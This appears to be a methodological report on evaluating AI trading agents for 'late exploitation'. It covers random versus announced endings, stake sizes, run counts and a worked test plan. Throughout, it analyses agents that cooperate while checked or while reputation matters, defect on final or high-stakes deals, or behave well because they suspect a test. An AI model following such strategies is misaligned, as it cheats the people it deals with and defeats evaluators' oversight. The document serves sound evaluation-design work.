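A short pause avoids the least informative inspections and adds few others. A long pause requires many more inspections, because the regulator must make up for the months when firms are safe from inspection. The best length depends on costs. If inspections are cheap, the regulator will inspect often to gather information, which may be enough to keep firms working, so fixed dates are best. Random timing becomes better as inspections or effort become more expensive.

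Varas and colleagues also considered the case where quality hardly persists and inspections are correspondingly cheap. Purely random timing is best in that case, because a firm could prepare for a known date at the last moment. AI agents are close to this extreme, because an agent that cheats in round six can deal honestly in round seven if it expects a check.

### Work that brings success and work that prevents failure

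The best timing also depends on what the work achieves. Suppose an inspection reveals any past shirking, and an agent caught shirking loses its project. The project may also end before the inspection, in success or failure. Compare an inspection at the end of year two with one that is equally likely at the end of year one or year three.

Some work mainly produces breakthroughs. Each year, a researcher who works has a 50% chance of a discovery that completes the project. One who shirks discovers nothing and is still there when the inspector comes, so either a fixed or a random inspection date is certain to catch the shirker. An honest researcher's project is still running after one, two and three years with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The inspector pays to check an honest researcher 25% of the time with the fixed date and 31% with the random one, so the predictable inspection is cheaper.

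Other work mainly prevents breakdowns. If a guard at a power plant shirks, there is a 50% chance each year of an accident that closes the plant. An honest guard's plant stays open, so the inspector always has to pay for the inspection. A shirking guard may cause an accident before the inspector arrives, in which case the threat of inspection has had no effect. Inspecting on the fixed date catches 25% of shirkers before an accident, compared with 31% for the random date. In this case, unpredictable timing deters more shirking for the same number of inspections.

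Choosing between two dates would not work for long, because a guard who got through year one without an inspection would know that none was coming until the end of year three. A constant chance of inspection removes these safe periods.

If shirking doesn't affect how long the project lasts, a fixed inspection schedule and a constant random rate can be equally good. Surprise has no advantage in this case because the evidence of shirking never disappears. In the model by Varas and colleagues, by contrast, a firm can slack off and then recover before the inspector comes, so it matters whether the firm knows the date. An evaluator that records every round is like an inspector who can detect old shirking. The agent can't undo a defection in round six by cooperating in round seven, so the evaluator doesn't need to keep secret when it will read the record.

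Trading agents are more like the guard than the researcher, because cheating is more likely than honest dealing to end a business relationship early. That gives marketplace operators who can't check every deal another reason to make their checks unpredictable.

### What nursing homes do between inspections

In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) measured how American nursing homes respond to inspections. State agencies visit each home without notice, at least once every 15 months and about once a year on average. The homes can still guess the date fairly well, because 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of an inspection in a given week is close to zero at first and rises sharply after about week 35.

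Researchers can usually observe compliance only during an inspection. Nursing homes are an exception because they must report daily staffing from payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues used these records for 2017 to 2019, patient data for 2013 to 2019 and inspection results for 2006 to 2019. They combined several measures, mainly hours of care per resident, into an index of effort and tracked it from one inspection to the next.

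Effort jumped in the week of the inspection, when homes seem to have called in extra staff. It then fell but stayed above normal for about 20 weeks, while inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. After that, effort stayed low and flat until the next inspection became likely, when it rose again. Patients' chances of survival followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in a home's effort went with 5.4% lower mortality.

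The survival rate predicted from patients' health before admission did not change over the inspection cycle, which suggests that homes did not have healthier patients when they expected inspectors. Homes also increased their effort sooner in states with shorter cycles, as one would expect if they were responding to the risk of an inspection.

Each further increase in this risk produced less additional effort, so spreading the same total risk evenly over the year should produce more effort overall. To estimate how much more, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which each home weighs the cost of effort against the benefit of doing well if inspectors come. They then simulated different timings for the same number of inspections. In the table, information is the share of the regulator's uncertainty about a home's quality that has been resolved, averaged over all weeks.

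| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Same week of every cycle | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Equally likely in every week | 978 | 54.8% |

Unpredictable inspection timing would save 92 more lives a year than the current timing, but would give the regulator 2.7% less information. The 10% increase in lives saved is the same benefit as carrying out 10% more inspections. Completely predictable dates would lead to about 115 more deaths a year and add almost no information.

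These figures are estimates from a model, not results from a trial comparing homes with and without unpredictable inspections. The 95% range for the additional lives saved is 88 to 96, but that covers only uncertainty about the model's parameters. Homes might respond to a new system in ways that the model leaves out.

The loss of information is small for reasons specific to this setting. About 47% of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which the model assumes the regulator already knows. The rest changes so quickly that its correlation with the last inspection halves in about 13 weeks. With one inspection a year, the regulator knows little about this changing part for most of the year, however the inspections are timed.

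### What a warning does to the evidence

Firms that prepare for an inspection may look more compliant than they usually are. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied this with food businesses in Los Angeles County that share a building, such as stalls in a food court. When inspectors visit several of them on the same day, all but the first may have warning. Makofske compared the results of 1,913 businesses on such days with their results on days when inspectors visited no one else in the building.

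Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious ones, on days with only one visit than on days with more than one. Serious violations are rare, so the increase is about one extra serious violation in every 36 visits. The full effect of a warning is probably larger, because the first business inspectors visit on a day with several visits has no warning either.

An inspection that firms prepare for can still be informative. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection and that nearly all of these responses stop as soon as it ends. Inspection ratings are therefore unlikely to show how good a home is in absolute terms, but they still predict which homes are better than others, presumably because a well-run home can prepare better than a badly run one.

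### Where the comparison with inspections fails

An inspector sees conditions that already exist on arrival, such as a dirty kitchen or a ward with too few nurses, and a firm can hide only part of them at short notice. In a test round, however, the evaluator sees a choice, and a late exploiter can make the honest choice as easily as a committed cooperator. The small loss of information in the nursing-home model therefore doesn't show how much information an evaluator loses by ending a test at random.

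Announcements also have opposite effects in the two settings. A regulator who announces an inspection tells a firm when good conduct will count most, while an evaluator who announces the last round tells an agent when it will stop counting. The closest equivalent to a last round in the nursing-home study is the quiet period from week 21 to week 30, when homes have little to fear. Inspectors rarely visit then, and Gandhi and colleagues could measure conduct in those weeks only because the payroll records cover every day.

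Inspection theory mostly leaves out this way of learning. Varas and colleagues considered only policies that keep the firm working hard at all times. An evaluator who wants to learn an agent's type has to give it an opportunity to misbehave without penalty instead.

The evaluator also has to watch when the agent takes that opportunity. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. In one version, the auditor checks every third round and the company knows which ones. The company reports truthfully in those four rounds and adds 0.05 to its figure in the other eight, so the auditor finds no discrepancy. Checking more often after a suspicious report also fails, because the reports the auditor checks are never suspicious.

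The company's perfect result disappears when the auditor picks the rounds at random and keeps them secret. If the company still misreported in eight of the 12 rounds, a random choice of four would miss all eight only once in 495 times. But Burnat and Davidson gave the company no payoffs, so it does not weigh the risk of being caught. A company that weighed that risk might report honestly in every round, so the auditor would not learn what it would do if nobody checked.

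### Using both kinds of run

An evaluator who wants to know an agent's type and also predict its conduct therefore needs both runs with an announced end and runs with a random end. The random-end runs should match deployment as closely as possible in their instructions, partners, ratings and chance of further deals. Each run should start with fresh copies of the agents, so that playing under one ending does not affect how they play under the other.

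| Conduct with a random end | Conduct in an announced last round | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | The agent is committed, did not take the ending into account, or suspects that its conduct still matters |
| Cooperates | Defects, though its partner has always cooperated | The agent is a late exploiter |
| Defects | Defects | The agent exploits partners even when it has a future to lose, or does not understand that it has one |
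| Defects | Cooperates | The agent is confused or is responding to some other difference between the runs |

Results from both kinds of run can go into one forecast. Let s be the share of deals in deployment in which the agent knows that its record no longer matters. The expected rate of cheating is then

s × (rate in announced last rounds) + (1 − s) × (rate in random-end runs).

Suppose that an agent cheats in 60% of announced last rounds and 1% of rounds with a random end. If, in 2% of its deals, it knows that its record no longer matters, it will cheat in about 2.2% of its deals overall. A forecast based only on random-end runs would be 1%, less than half that rate, and one based only on announced last rounds would be 60%. If the share of deals in which the agent knows its record no longer matters rises to 10%, perhaps because users often tell their agents that they are about to close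 an account, the forecast rises to 6.9%. If a marketplace announces that it is closing, 60% may be the relevant figure for the final deals.

The forecast depends on how well the random-end runs match deployment. In their study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release. Where they could compare the methods, simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, its predicted rates were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

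The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without these differences, the biggest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The study covered only single chatbot replies, but it suggests that evaluators of trading agents should take particular care to reproduce the tools and rating rules the agents will have in deployment.

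Runs with an announced end are harder to make realistic, so agents may be more likely to recognise them as tests. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks evaluators test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. An agent that suspects a test may keep up its good record to the end, so cooperation in the last round is weaker evidence of commitment than defection is of exploitation.

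An agent's reasoning does not always reveal whether it suspected a test. In *SayDo*, the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion.

An evaluator can also combine a random length with an announced last round. The agents learn at the start that the number of ordinary rounds is random and that the evaluator will announce one final round just before it begins. In the running example, an exploiter whose partner cooperates until betrayed gains 2 points by defecting in an ordinary round, but then gets 1 point in the final round instead of 5. It therefore does best to wait for the announcement. Since agents can't count backward from a known last round, they have less reason to defect in earlier rounds, and more of them should reach the final round still trusted by their partner.

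However, the promise of a profitable final round gives the exploiter another reason to cooperate until then, and traders in deployment may never receive such a notice. The agent would then look better behaved in the ordinary rounds than it will be in deployment. An evaluator who uses this design to find exploiters still needs separate random-end runs to predict what the agents will do.

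## Choosing the stakes, the number of rounds and the number of runs

An evaluator who uses both announced and random ends still has to choose the length of each run, the stakes of each round and the number of runs. These choices usually compete for one budget. A budget of 3,000 rounds allows 300 runs of ten rounds or 30 runs of 100. The short runs are much better for catching late exploiters, because each run has only one last round, so the evaluator sees 300 last rounds instead of 30.

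### What extra rounds add

An agent that defects only in the last round cooperates in 90% of rounds in a ten-round run and 99% in a 100-round run. Its cooperation rate therefore rises with the length of the run, even though it follows the same strategy. Compared with an honest agent that defects by mistake in 2% of rounds, it looks worse over ten rounds, the same over 50 and better over 100.

Extra rounds have some uses. A run has to be longer than the end zone so that the evaluator can compare the ending with earlier good conduct. Long runs also show how often an agent defects by mistake when it has no reason to cheat, which the evaluator needs to know before drawing conclusions from a defection in the last round.

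A theorem in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) seems to support using very long tests. In the paper's model, one agent deals with an endless series of partners, each of whom deals with it once and sees the public record. The record contains only noisy signs of what the agent did. For example, a parcel may go missing even though the agent sent it. The agent is either a committed type that always acts the same way or a self-interested type that would gain by acting differently. The paper proves that if the agent is self-interested, partners eventually become certain of this in every equilibrium, so it cannot keep a false reputation for ever.

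The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose partners never find out. Their estimate of the agent's type must then settle at some level.
2. It can settle only if they expect a self-interested agent to act just like a committed one.
3. A missing parcel would then tell them nothing about the agent's type, so they would go on trusting it.
4. A self-interested agent could therefore cheat at almost no cost, and it would do so. Partners would be wrong to expect committed behaviour from it, which contradicts step 2.

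Each act of cheating can look like bad luck, but repeated cheating changes how often things go wrong, and that change is visible in a long enough record.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, in a game without a last round. It puts no bound on how many rounds that takes, so an evaluator can't use it to decide how long a game should be. In Cripps and colleagues' example, every equilibrium starts with a long spell of nearly committed play if the agent is patient enough. The result also depends on partners seeing moves with some noise. If they see every move exactly, as in most of the games that researchers give to AI agents, a self-interested agent can keep a false reputation permanently, because a single lapse would expose it.

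Even with noise, the number of rounds needed depends on how often the exploiter cheats, which the exploiter chooses. Suppose an honest agent's deals go wrong 5% of the time. The table shows roughly how many rounds it takes, on average, for the record to favour the correct type by 20 to 1.

| Share of the exploiter's deals that go wrong | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 145 |
| 6% | 3,000 |
| 5.5% | 11,700 |

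These figures assume the evaluator knows the honest rate is exactly 5%. An error of half a percentage point in that rate would completely hide the exploiter in the last row.

### How length changes scores when nobody is tempted

A game's length can affect an agent's score even when cheating brings no gain. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model in a simulated company. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Agents lost nothing by sharing information. The prompt told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue, and showed the current round and the total number of rounds.

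The main experiment lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 10 and 30. They compared the number of completed tasks with the number a simple program completed by always asking, sharing and submitting immediately.

| Model | Tasks completed, 10 rounds | Tasks completed, 30 rounds | Requests answered, 10 rounds | Requests answered, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% of the program's total | 83% | 100% | 87% |
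| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 68% | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 61% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 39% | 100% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 49% | 87% | 63% |
| o3 | 15% | 25% | 52% | 51% |

Most of the models answered a smaller share of requests in the longer runs. An agent gained nothing by refusing, so this decline is not late exploitation. The figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether agents became less helpful near the end or much earlier. Part of the decline may come from the way the game counts requests, since even the program's rate fell to 96.5% over 30 rounds. The measure is also uncertain, because the paper gives o3-mini's rate for the same 20-round runs as 95% in its main results and 71% in the comparison of lengths.

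The task counts are easier to interpret. Over ten rounds, GPT-5 mini completed more tasks than o3-mini (66 against 55), but over 30 rounds it completed fewer (123 against 155), although the margins of error overlap in the longer runs. An evaluator who tested at only one length could rank two models in the wrong order for a longer deployment. These models are now old, but it is still a simple precaution to test at the length that agents will meet in deployment and to avoid comparing scores from runs of different lengths.

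Yadav and colleagues also separated unwillingness from inability. o3 completed 95% as many tasks as the program when the system answered every request automatically, so it knew how to do the work. It completed only 15% when the system made all the requests and left o3 to answer them. If a trading agent often fails to deliver, evaluators can likewise automate delivery in some runs and see whether the failures disappear.

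### How long runs last under a random end

With a random end, the evaluator sets the chance that a run ends after each round, but not how long each run lasts. If that chance is 10%, the probability that a run reaches round ten is 0.9⁹, or 39%, because it has to continue after each of the first nine rounds.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average length | Half of runs are over by | Runs that reach round 10 | Runs that reach round 50 |
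|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 rounds | round 3 | 8% | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 10% | 10 rounds | round 7 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 20 rounds | round 14 | 63% | 8% |
| 2% | 50 rounds | round 35 | 83% | 37% |

Suppose an evaluator wants 30 runs that reach round 50. If each run has a 10% chance of ending after each round, that takes about 5,200 runs and 52,000 rounds in total. With a 2% chance, it takes about 80 runs and 4,000 rounds.

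If chance alone decides when a run ends, the runs that reach round 50 are a fair sample of all runs. But if partners can walk away, the sample is biased, because an agent that cheats in round six may lose its partner in round seven. The long runs would then mostly contain agents that had behaved well, so conduct would seem to improve with time.

Lowering the chance that the game ends after each round also changes what the test measures, because an agent that expects 49 more rounds has more to lose by cheating than one that expects nine. An evaluator who needs long runs for practical reasons may therefore give agents stronger incentives to behave well than they will have in deployment.

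### How large a stake makes defection pay

Agents in deployment will not always trade for the same amount. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9 and one round is worth m times the usual amount, while every later round is worth the usual amount. The partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round.

If the agent defects in the large round, it gets 5m instead of 3m, a gain of 2m. It then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the expected loss is 2 × 9 = 18. Defection pays when 2m is more than 18, which means that the round must be worth more than nine times the usual. For any payoffs, the condition is

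m > δ(R − P) ÷ ((1 − δ)(T − R)).

With the running payoffs, the limit is the expected number of later rounds. It is 3 when the chance of ending is 25%, 19 when it is 5% and 49 when it is 2%.

A test in which every round has the same stake can therefore miss an exploiter, however many rounds it lasts. The agent cooperates at the ordinary stake because cheating would forfeit nine future rounds, but it would cheat on the first deal worth ten times as much. Some drug vendors similarly fill small orders honestly, then keep the payment for a large one without delivering it.

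The limit depends heavily on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once loses only 3 points in the next round, or 2.7 on average because that round may not happen, so it gains by defecting in any round worth more than 1.35 times the usual. With an announced end, the limit depends on when the large round comes. If the large round is the fifth of ten and the partner never forgives, an exploiter does better to defect then than to wait until round ten only if the large round is worth more than six times the usual.

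### Advisers who tell the truth until it matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) gives the classic model of this behaviour. In it, an agent must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The agent can judge the adviser only by its past behaviour, so an adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An adviser that wants the agent to go wrong can build credibility in the same way. It tells the truth while little is at stake, then lies when one lie will gain it more than continued trust would.

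Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a game of this type on people. In each of 20 periods, a sender learned whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver then guessed the number, choosing any value from 0 to 1, and afterwards learned the truth. Human senders earned more the further the guess was from the truth. In the main version, 20% of senders were machines that never lied, and period five counted five times as much as any other.

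In the sequential equilibrium, about 14% of the human senders tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth. The share can't be much higher, because receivers would then distrust everyone in period five. It rises to 18% if period five counts ten times as much, and falls to 7.5% if only 10% of senders are machines.

In the main version, people used the tactic in roughly 28% of cases, about twice as often as the equilibrium predicts. The rate hardly changed with the stake or the share of machines, and Ettinger and Jehiel put it at about 25% across several variants. Senders who used the tactic also earned more than those who did not, whereas in equilibrium every tactic that people use should earn the same.

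Receivers were too trusting, which a simple error can explain. The experimenters had told them that human senders lie half of the time on average. Suppose a receiver takes this to mean a 50% chance of a lie in every period. Only one human in 16 would then tell the truth four times in a row, so after four true messages the receiver is 80% sure that the sender is a machine and puts the chance of a lie in period five at 10%. But if 28% of human senders tell the truth until period five and then lie, and all the others have already lied, the real chance is 53%. An evaluator makes the same mistake by applying an agent's average cheating rate from past runs to every round.

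Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, asked how the stakes should change over time if one of the players can set them. In their model, an adviser who prefers to be honest advises a decision-maker who may secretly want a different outcome. A biased decision-maker who acts on its bias reveals it and stops getting useful advice. If the possible bias is large, the stakes start small and grow just enough to leave a biased decision-maker indifferent between acting on its bias now and waiting. With a bias of 1 in the model's units, each period counts four times as much as the one before, so the last of ten periods accounts for 75% of the total stakes.

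Neither side in this model wants to find out early whether the decision-maker is biased, because exposure would end a relationship that benefits both. A marketplace operator may have the same preference and start new agents on small deals. For an evaluator, though, small deals are a problem because an exploiter gives up little by keeping a clean record on them, as Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment with growing stakes also suggested.

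An evaluator can also put the largest stakes first. In a ten-round run with an announced end and a partner that cooperates until betrayed, an exploiter does best to defect in round one if each round is worth less than half the one before. If each is worth exactly half, it earns the same whichever round it first defects in. Steeply falling stakes can therefore reveal defection in the first round that equal stakes would not reveal until the tenth. But few real relationships begin with their largest deal, so the defection rate in these runs is weak evidence of when the agent would cheat in deployment.

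### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent defects late in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no late defection in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. When p is 3%, that chance is just under 5%. A rate above 3% would very probably have shown up at least once, so if no run shows late defection, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit.

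| Runs without a late defection | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Anthropic's frontier models have perfect records against the program that always cooperates, but each model played it only once in the standard prisoner's dilemma, so the first row applies. One run without late defection is consistent with almost any rate of late defection.

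How low the limit needs to be depends on the scale of deployment. If an operator expects 10,000 trading relationships, a limit of 1% still allows 100 betrayals. One late defection in 100 runs raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%, so an evaluator should not dismiss it as a fluke and report the other 99 runs as clean.

Comparing two agents takes more runs than checking one. An evaluator needs about 430 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between late-defection rates of 5% and 10%. For rates of 30% and 60%, about 40 runs of each are enough.

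### When 300 runs are worth fewer

The table assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the situations of interest. Several common practices break this assumption:

- The evaluator sets the model to choose its most likely reply every time. Runs with the same prompt and partner may then be nearly identical, and 300 of them tell the evaluator little more than one.
- Agents remember earlier runs, or share a memory with other copies.
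- Several copies of a model play in the same run. Their final moves respond to the same events, so ten agents in one run don't count as ten runs.
- All runs use one scenario. The limit then applies to that scenario, and a different product or a differently worded instruction could produce another rate.

Statisticians correct for such groups by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. For example, if ρ is 0.1, 300 clean runs split evenly across ten scenarios are equivalent to about 77 independent runs, and the upper limit is 3.8%. Split across 30 scenarios, they are equivalent to about 158, and the limit is 1.9%. It is therefore better to use more scenarios with fewer runs each. If no run contains a late defection, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the results and has to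 estimate it from other agents that do defect.

### How to read the results

The evaluator should choose the main measure before looking at the data. If an honest agent has a 5% chance of producing a suspicious result in any one round, an evaluator who searches 20 rounds will find at least one false alarm 64% of the time. For late exploitation, the natural measure is the share of runs in which the agent defects in the last round on a partner that has cooperated throughout.

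**When runs differ in length, it helps to compare rounds by their distance from the end.** Suppose an agent always defects in the last round and never before, and the evaluator plays 100 runs each of 8, 12 and 20 rounds. If the evaluator groups the results by round number, the defection rate is 33% in round 8, 50% in round 12, 100% in round 20 and zero in every other round. If the evaluator groups them by distance from the end, the rate is 100% in the last round and zero in all earlier rounds.

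The same alignment is also a check on runs with a random end. The agents do not know which round will be the last, so their behavior should not change as it approaches. If it does, either the agents are getting information about when the run will end, or defection is causing runs to stop.

Evaluators should calculate the last-round defection rate separately for rounds that follow a partner's defection and rounds that follow a partner's cooperation. Suppose an agent defects in 53 of 100 last rounds. In 40 of the 100 rounds the partner had just defected, and the agent defected in 38 of them. In the other 60 the partner had just cooperated, and the agent defected in 15. Most of the 53 defections are therefore retaliation. The rate that bears on exploitation is 15 out of 60, or 25%, and the evaluator should compare it with the rate after a partner's cooperation in the middle of a run. If that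 mid-run rate is 2%, the end of the run accounts for about 23 percentage points.

**Evaluations should compare several announced lengths.** If every run is announced as ten rounds long, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent defects near the end because the run is ending or because it has played about ten rounds.

| Where defection begins in runs of 8, 12 and 20 rounds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
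| Rounds 8, 12 and 20 | The agent responds to the last round |
| Rounds 6, 10 and 18 | The agent has an end zone of three rounds |
| Round 10 in both longer runs, and never in the shortest | The agent has learned to expect ten-round games, or its play deteriorates as the record grows |
| Rounds 4, 6 and 10 | The agent may be dividing each run into halves, which the reputation models do not predict |

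Finally, the evaluator should calculate margins of error from runs, not from rounds. A 20-round run in which both players defect from round five on contains 16 defections by the agent but only one breakdown.

### A worked plan

Suppose a marketplace operator wants to know whether a new agent would exploit its users' trading partners. The operator expects most deals to be for ordinary amounts, with one in 100 worth about 20 times as much. It plans to test the agent with the running payoffs and the instructions that users will give their agents.

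| Purpose | Ending | Runs | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find late exploitation | Announced: 8, 12 or 20 rounds | 100 of each | 4,000 |
| Measure ordinary conduct | Random, 10% chance of ending | 300 | 3,000 |
| Test a moderate stake | Random, with round three worth 5 times the usual | 200 | 2,000 |
| Test a high stake | Random, with round three worth 20 times the usual | 200 | 2,000 |

1. **Prepare the scenarios.** The evaluator writes 30 scenarios with different goods, partners and wording, and spreads each set of runs evenly across them. Every run starts with fresh copies that have no memory of earlier runs.
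2. **Check understanding.** Before the main runs, the evaluator confirms that the agent can state the payoffs and responds sensibly to different chances of another round.
3. **Choose the partners.** In the announced-end and high-stakes runs, the partner is a program that cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. A program that forgave everything would give an exploiter no reason to wait. In the runs that measure ordinary conduct, the partners are other AI agents with the rating system they will have in deployment.
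4. **State the rules exactly.** In announced-end runs, the prompt gives the number of rounds and states that nothing carries over. In the runs with a large round, the prompt describes how the partner responds to defection, reveals the stake when round three begins and states that later rounds return to normal. The stakes of 5 and 20 lie on either side of the limit of nine.
5. **Fix the main measure.** It is the rate of defection in announced last rounds after a partner has cooperated throughout.

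In an invented example, the agent defects before the last round in 20 of the 300 announced-end runs, or about 0.6% a round. The partner then stops cooperating, so the evaluator excludes these runs from the main measure. In the remaining 280, the agent defects in the last round 28 times, or 10%, with a margin of roughly 7% to 14%. This last-round rate is about the same at all three lengths, so the evaluator might conclude that the agent is responding to the end of the run.

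In the random-end runs, the agent defects on cooperating partners in 0.6% of rounds, the same as its ordinary rate of slips. About 81% of the runs with a large round reach round three, and removing those with an earlier slip leaves about 160 at each stake. The agent defects in 1 of these runs when the stake is 5 times the usual, and in 16 when it is 20 times. It therefore behaves like a late exploiter in about one run in ten, and a large deal triggers this as often as a last round does.

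The operator can then estimate the damage. If 1% of deals are worth 20 times the usual amount, the agent would cheat in about 0.7% of all deals, but those deals would account for 2.2% of the money. This estimate excludes deals in which the agent knows that its record no longer matters. The operator would add those using the forecast that combines both kinds of run.

The evaluator should also look at each scenario's results separately. Suppose that 20 of the 28 last-round defections come from three scenarios in which the user mentions leaving the market. The agent would have defected in about 70% of last rounds in those scenarios and in 3% elsewhere. The operator would need to know how often real users mention leaving, and could consider holding payments in escrow when they do.

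### How the plan could miss an exploiter

If none of the 280 last rounds had contained a defection, the plan could still have missed an exploiter for several reasons.

The agent may cheat only rarely. Even if the runs were fully independent, 280 runs without cheating would leave an upper limit of about 1.1% on the cheating rate. Similar results within scenarios would raise that limit to about 2%.

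The agent may also expect to gain from a good record after the test, whatever the prompt states. The agent in the earlier example expects 1,000 more deals if it passes and none if it fails, so at 3 points a deal, it would lose 3,000 points by failing. Defecting gains it 2 points at the usual stake and proportionally more at higher stakes, so the stake would have to be more than 1,500 times the usual for the gain to exceed the loss. Raising the stake from 20 to 2,000 times the usual might pass that threshold in theory, but the agent may not value points in a prompt as it would real money, and such an extreme stake could make it suspect a test.

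Some exploiters may wait for a condition that none of the 30 scenarios includes, such as a payment tool that works or a partner that has stopped checking deliveries. More runs of the same scenarios would not expose them, because they would behave well in every run.

An agent can also cheat slightly, for example by sending goods a little worse than it promised. A game whose only moves are cooperate and defect can't represent this. In deployment, the agent's partners would see only a few more complaints than usual. If the cheating raised the failure rate from 5% to 6%, the evaluator would need thousands of deals to detect it.

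The agent may also change after the test. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of long-run reputation should allow for recurring uncertainty about an agent's type, for example because the type can change over time. When a developer updates the model or its instructions, the evaluator becomes uncertain about the agent's type again and has to repeat at least the announced-end and high-stakes runs.
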